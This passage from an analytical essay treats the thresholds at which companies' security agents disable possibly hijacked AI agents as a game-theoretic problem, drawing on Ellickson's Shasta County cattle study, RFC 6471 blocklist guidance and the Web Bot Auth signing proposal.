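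Suppose the delivery firm also runs a server, and the warehouse company's agents visit it. Each side's security agent has 10,000 encounters a year with the other side's agents. In 200 of them, the visiting agent is hostile, perhaps because an attacker has hijacked it. The costs and evidence are the same as before, and this example leaves out bystanders for now.

Each company's own misses and false alarms cost it 9,400 a year, in thousands of dollars, if it uses the private threshold and 16,200 if it uses the social one. The other side's false alarms also cost it 60 each, for a yearly total of 43,400 if the other side uses the private threshold and 1,300 if it uses the social one. The table gives one company's total loss, rounded after adding.

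| This company's threshold | Other company uses 4.8% | Other company uses 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Private, 4.8% | 52,800 | 10,700 |
| Social, 45% | 59,600 | 17,400 |

Each company saves about 6,800 by using the private threshold, whichever threshold the other uses. So both use it and end up losing 52,800, about three times what they would lose if both used the social threshold. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse when both act selfishly than when neither does.

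Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each company uses the social threshold until the other breaks the agreement, and then uses the private threshold for ever. Let *d* be the weight a company gives to next year's losses compared with this year's. It is lower if the company is impatient or expects the relationship to end. A company that keeps the agreement loses 17,400 every year, which adds up to 17,400/(1 − *d*). A company that cheats loses only 10,700 in the first year but 52,800 in every later one, or 10,700 + 52,800*d*/(1 − *d*). After multiplying both totals by 1 − *d*, keeping the agreement is better when

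17,400 < 10,700(1 − *d*) + 52,800*d*,

which simplifies to 6,700 < 42,100*d*, or *d* greater than about 0.16. Even a company that expected an 84% chance of the relationship ending within the year would keep the agreement, if it were otherwise patient.

A threat to punish forever may be hard to believe, since both companies would soon want to return to the agreement. But punishing for a single year at the private threshold is almost as effective. The company that cheated then loses an extra 35,400 in the second year, so *d* only has to exceed 0.19.

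### When the agreement fails

If both companies know which year will be their last, neither has a reason to keep to the agreement in that year. The threat of punishment then can't deter either of them from breaking it the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start. The same problem arises when two agents meet only once. Reid and colleagues distinguish organisations that deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules from those whose agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. The shared server is an example of the first, and an agreement is much more likely to last there.

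Agreement is also harder when one company's agents visit the other less often. Using the social threshold costs the warehouse company about 6,800 a year. If its agents visit the delivery firm 10,000 times a year, the company saves 42,100 when the delivery firm uses that threshold too. Below about 1,600 visits, the saving is smaller than the cost, and the company should refuse however much it values the future. The delivery firm could still pay the company to agree, because the company's use of the social threshold is worth 42,100 to the firm.

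Neither company can see the other's threshold, but each can count false alarms, the times its harmless agents lose their accounts. Over a year, the private threshold produces 723 false alarms and the social threshold 21, so the difference is unmistakable. Even in 100 visits by harmless agents, the private threshold produces two or more false alarms over 99% of the time, compared with only 2% for the social threshold. However, a company that checked after every 100 such visits and treated two false alarms as proof of cheating would probably accuse an honest partner within a year.

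Small violations are harder to detect. Lowering the threshold from 45% to 30% raises the number of false alarms from 21 to about 57 a year, but the delivery firm could see a similar increase without any cheating. At the social threshold, the warehouse company correctly disables about 39 hostile agents a year. If the delivery firm hasn't noticed that an attacker hijacked those agents, it will count them as false alarms too, for a total of 60 instead of 21. Slow detection also weakens the threat of punishment. If cheating goes unnoticed for five years, *d* has to be at least 0.69 to prevent it.

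Bystanders have no part in the agreement. If the two companies choose the threshold that minimises their own combined losses, they leave out *b*, and the threshold is

(*c* + *h*) / (*B* + *c* + *h*) = 65/165,

or about 39%. That is below the social threshold of 45%, but the difference matters little here. Moving from 45% to 39% saves each company about 80 a year and costs bystanders about 170 for each company. If each response cost bystanders 80 instead of 10, however, the social threshold would be 88%, and the companies would still choose 39%.

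The companies also ignore benefits to outsiders. If stopping an attack saves other firms 300, the social threshold is 16%, so the agreement makes the companies too reluctant to respond. The excess loss is about 7,000 per company, still far less than the 21,700 at the private threshold.

### Straying cattle in Shasta County

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, neighbours would reach the same arrangement whatever the law said about who pays for damage. By that reasoning, the two companies would settle on 39% with or without liability. Coase's main example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. For *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied how neighbours handle this problem in Shasta County, a rural part of northern California.

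The county divides its land into "open range", where a cattle owner generally owes nothing for accidental damage to unfenced land, and "closed range", where the owner must pay. Ellickson found no case in which the distinction affected how residents settled a dispute. Residents relied on local norms because learning and enforcing the law cost more than most of the losses were worth, not because bargaining was easy.

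Under those norms, owners were responsible for their animals everywhere, but victims put up with minor damage. A landowner who found a stray cow would phone its owner, who would apologise and fetch it. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbour's animal for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never asked for payment. Most residents expected to be on both sides of such incidents, so they expected their losses to balance over time. The two companies have the same reason to hold back.

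Neighbours also shared water, repaired fences and served together in the volunteer fire department, so a debt in one area could offset a debt in another. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a rancher's cattle and declined the hay he was offered in return, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt. Companies that deal with each other in several areas could do something similar. The delivery firm might offer cheaper deliveries to a warehouse company that has little to gain from mutual restraint.

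Punishment usually started with gossip. If that failed, victims might drive the trespassing livestock somewhere inconvenient for their owner or threaten to kill them, and a few did kill or injure them. Killing the animals was a crime, but residents thought measured retaliation was justified.

The norms worked less well with people who had weaker ties to the community. Ranchers who let their cattle roam the mountains in summer were less careful about the neighbours they met there. Neither gossip nor neighbours' complaints to the cattlemen's association changed the behaviour of Frank Ellis, a large-scale rancher who had lived in the county for about ten years and cared little about his reputation. Ellickson found only two cases in which victims of straying animals in the area had turned to lawyers, and local people regarded all four people involved as outsiders or eccentrics.

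These findings come mainly from interviews in one county, where people did not have to judge whether a cow was hostile. The habit of telephoning first is probably the most useful part for security agents, but it depends on knowing whom to call. Ranchers could usually learn that from the brand on the animal.

The article became part of Ellickson's book *Order without law* (1991). He proposed that a group's norms tend to maximise the total wealth of its members, which would leave outsiders in the same position as bystanders to the companies' agreement. *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review in Reason, objects that he doesn't explore where such norms come from. His work therefore gives companies little guidance on how to create them.

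### Blocklists for email

People who run email systems have tried to write their norms down. Before accepting a message, a mail server can look up the sender's address in a shared blocklist of suspected spammers. A mistaken entry can stop an innocent sender's mail from reaching thousands of organisations.

Lewis and Sergeant (2012) set out guidance for operators of public blocklists in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, commonly known as RFC 6471. There were more than 700 such lists at the time. A research group on spam agreed on the text, which is informational advice rather than an internet standard.

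The guidance lets operators choose any criteria, including a low threshold, provided they publish and follow them. They may block a whole range of addresses because of abuse from a few, even if innocent senders lose mail, as long as they disclose how aggressive the list is. Lewis and Sergeant even accept "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator, if the operator discloses the practice. Disclosure addresses one weakness of the two-company agreement, because mail administrators can see an operator's criteria before deciding whether to use its list.

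The rules on correcting mistakes are stricter:

- Operators should let entries expire unless the reason for them remains, and keep a record of why they made each one.
- They should offer a private way to request removal and answer within two days. They must answer within seven, unless they have already told the person that further discussion is pointless.
- They must not charge for removal or for handling a request faster.

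Many spam blocklist operators can remove an address without asking questions, because they will catch it again if the spam resumes. This works when a little more spam does little damage. It would be dangerous on the shared server, where a hijacked agent might copy every customer list before anyone caught it again.

Where it is safe to correct false alarms quickly, doing so can achieve much of what a higher threshold would, as the limited suspension did. If quick restoration cut the other company's cost per false alarm from 60 to 5, agreeing on the best threshold for the pair would save each company only about 1,100 a year instead of more than 35,000. Companies can also verify a prompt reply far more easily than a probability.

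List operators have some reason to follow the guidance, since an administrator who keeps losing wanted mail can switch to another list. But the administrator may never hear about a small sender's missing messages. Avoiding a list is the main penalty available, and Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) highlighted the advice to avoid lists that charge for removal.

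Evidence on compliance is anecdotal, and there seems to be no independent study of how many operators follow the rules. Lewis and Sergeant report that some operators had demanded fees or charitable donations for removal. Several had closed their lists by marking the entire internet as abusive, sometimes without warning, to make administrators stop using them. But one popular list had a record of shutting off faulty detectors, deleting every entry they had produced and publishing an explanation. Bortzmeyer (2012), in *RFC 6471*, a French commentary on the guidance, says operators vary widely in seriousness and honesty. These accounts date from when the guidance appeared, so they can't show whether it improved operators' conduct.

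### Giving AI agents a brand

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies how Web Bot Auth, a scheme for identifying automated visitors to websites, would work. The agent signs each request with a private cryptographic key and names a web address where its operator publishes the matching public key. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then recognise the same address on later visits. This could turn many one-off meetings into repeated ones.

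A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An agent with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too.

#### What is in use and what is proposed

Companies already use parts of the scheme. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes how the company checks signatures in its programme for verified bots, and introduces a similar category for agents that act for individual users. Akamai, which also protects websites, says it verifies signatures and lets customers allow, challenge, delay or block identified visitors. A harmless agent that identifies itself can still lose access, for example because a shop doesn't want price-comparison services to visit.

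*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed products and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published stable identifying details that a website could check, six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that voluntary schemes are ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves.

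The common specification is still a draft. Meunier and Major's September 2026 version comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes public lists of agents and an information card for each.

#### No procedure for appeals

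Web Bot Auth has nothing like the email guidance on removing mistaken entries. A website may refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, which gives the agent a second chance to identify itself. But the draft doesn't require the website to explain a block, review it or answer a complaint. It also provides no way for websites to share assessments of an agent, so neither false accusations nor corrections can spread through the protocol.

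The email guidance sets out how people who block others should behave, whereas Web Bot Auth mainly sets out how visitors should identify themselves. The two could be combined. An agent's card could include a contact address, which a website could use to send the reason for a block, its expiry date and a way to challenge the block. The delivery firm could then explain within minutes that the odd requests came from a new task.

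### What happens to agents that don't sign

Identification can help most harmless agents but hurt those that remain anonymous. Suppose 70% of harmless agents sign their requests but only 10% of hostile ones do. Of the usual 10,000 agents, 6,860 harmless and 20 hostile ones sign, and 2,940 harmless and 180 hostile ones don't. The next table assumes that the warehouse company takes these rates into account and keeps its private threshold of 4.8%.

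| Agent | Probability of hostility before other evidence | Chance that a harmless agent loses its account |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent, if nobody signs | 2% | 7.4% |
| Signed | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Unsigned | 5.8% | 18% |

False alarms fall from 723 to about 595, and misses from 58 to 38, so the company and harmless agents as a group both benefit. But a harmless agent that doesn't sign is more than twice as likely to lose its account as before. Before any other evidence comes in, an unsigned agent has a 5.8% probability of being hostile. That is already above the private threshold, so a company that didn't wait for more evidence would disable every unsigned agent. At the social threshold, about 1.1% of harmless unsigned agents would lose their accounts.

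Meunier and Major insist that a website learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, which is nearly true while signing is rare. If one harmless agent in 30 signed and no hostile ones did, the probability that an unsigned agent was hostile would be 2.07% instead of 2%. A missing signature becomes stronger evidence of hostility as more harmless agents sign, unless hostile agents sign just as often.

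Some harmless operators can't easily join. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, argues that individuals, small businesses and research groups often have no stable web address at which to publish a key, so websites treat their agents as anonymous automation and deny them access, however well they behave. Singh has an interest in the matter because he runs software for the solution he proposes, and he doesn't measure how often this happens.

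Singh proposes a shared directory that publishes keys for many small operators while each keeps its own private key. This creates another risk for innocent agents, because at least one widely used verification programme treats every key in a directory as belonging to the same agent. If one operator misbehaves, all the others could lose their access. Singh recommends giving each operator a separate address within the directory. He would also require the directory's host to be able to withdraw an operator's key, but his requirements don't include a right of appeal.

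Attackers can also publish keys. If hostile agents signed as often as harmless ones, signing would no longer separate the two groups. An attacker who hijacked the delivery firm's agent might not need a new key, because the agent could keep signing with the firm's key. The warehouse company could still use the signature to identify whom to ask about the odd requests.
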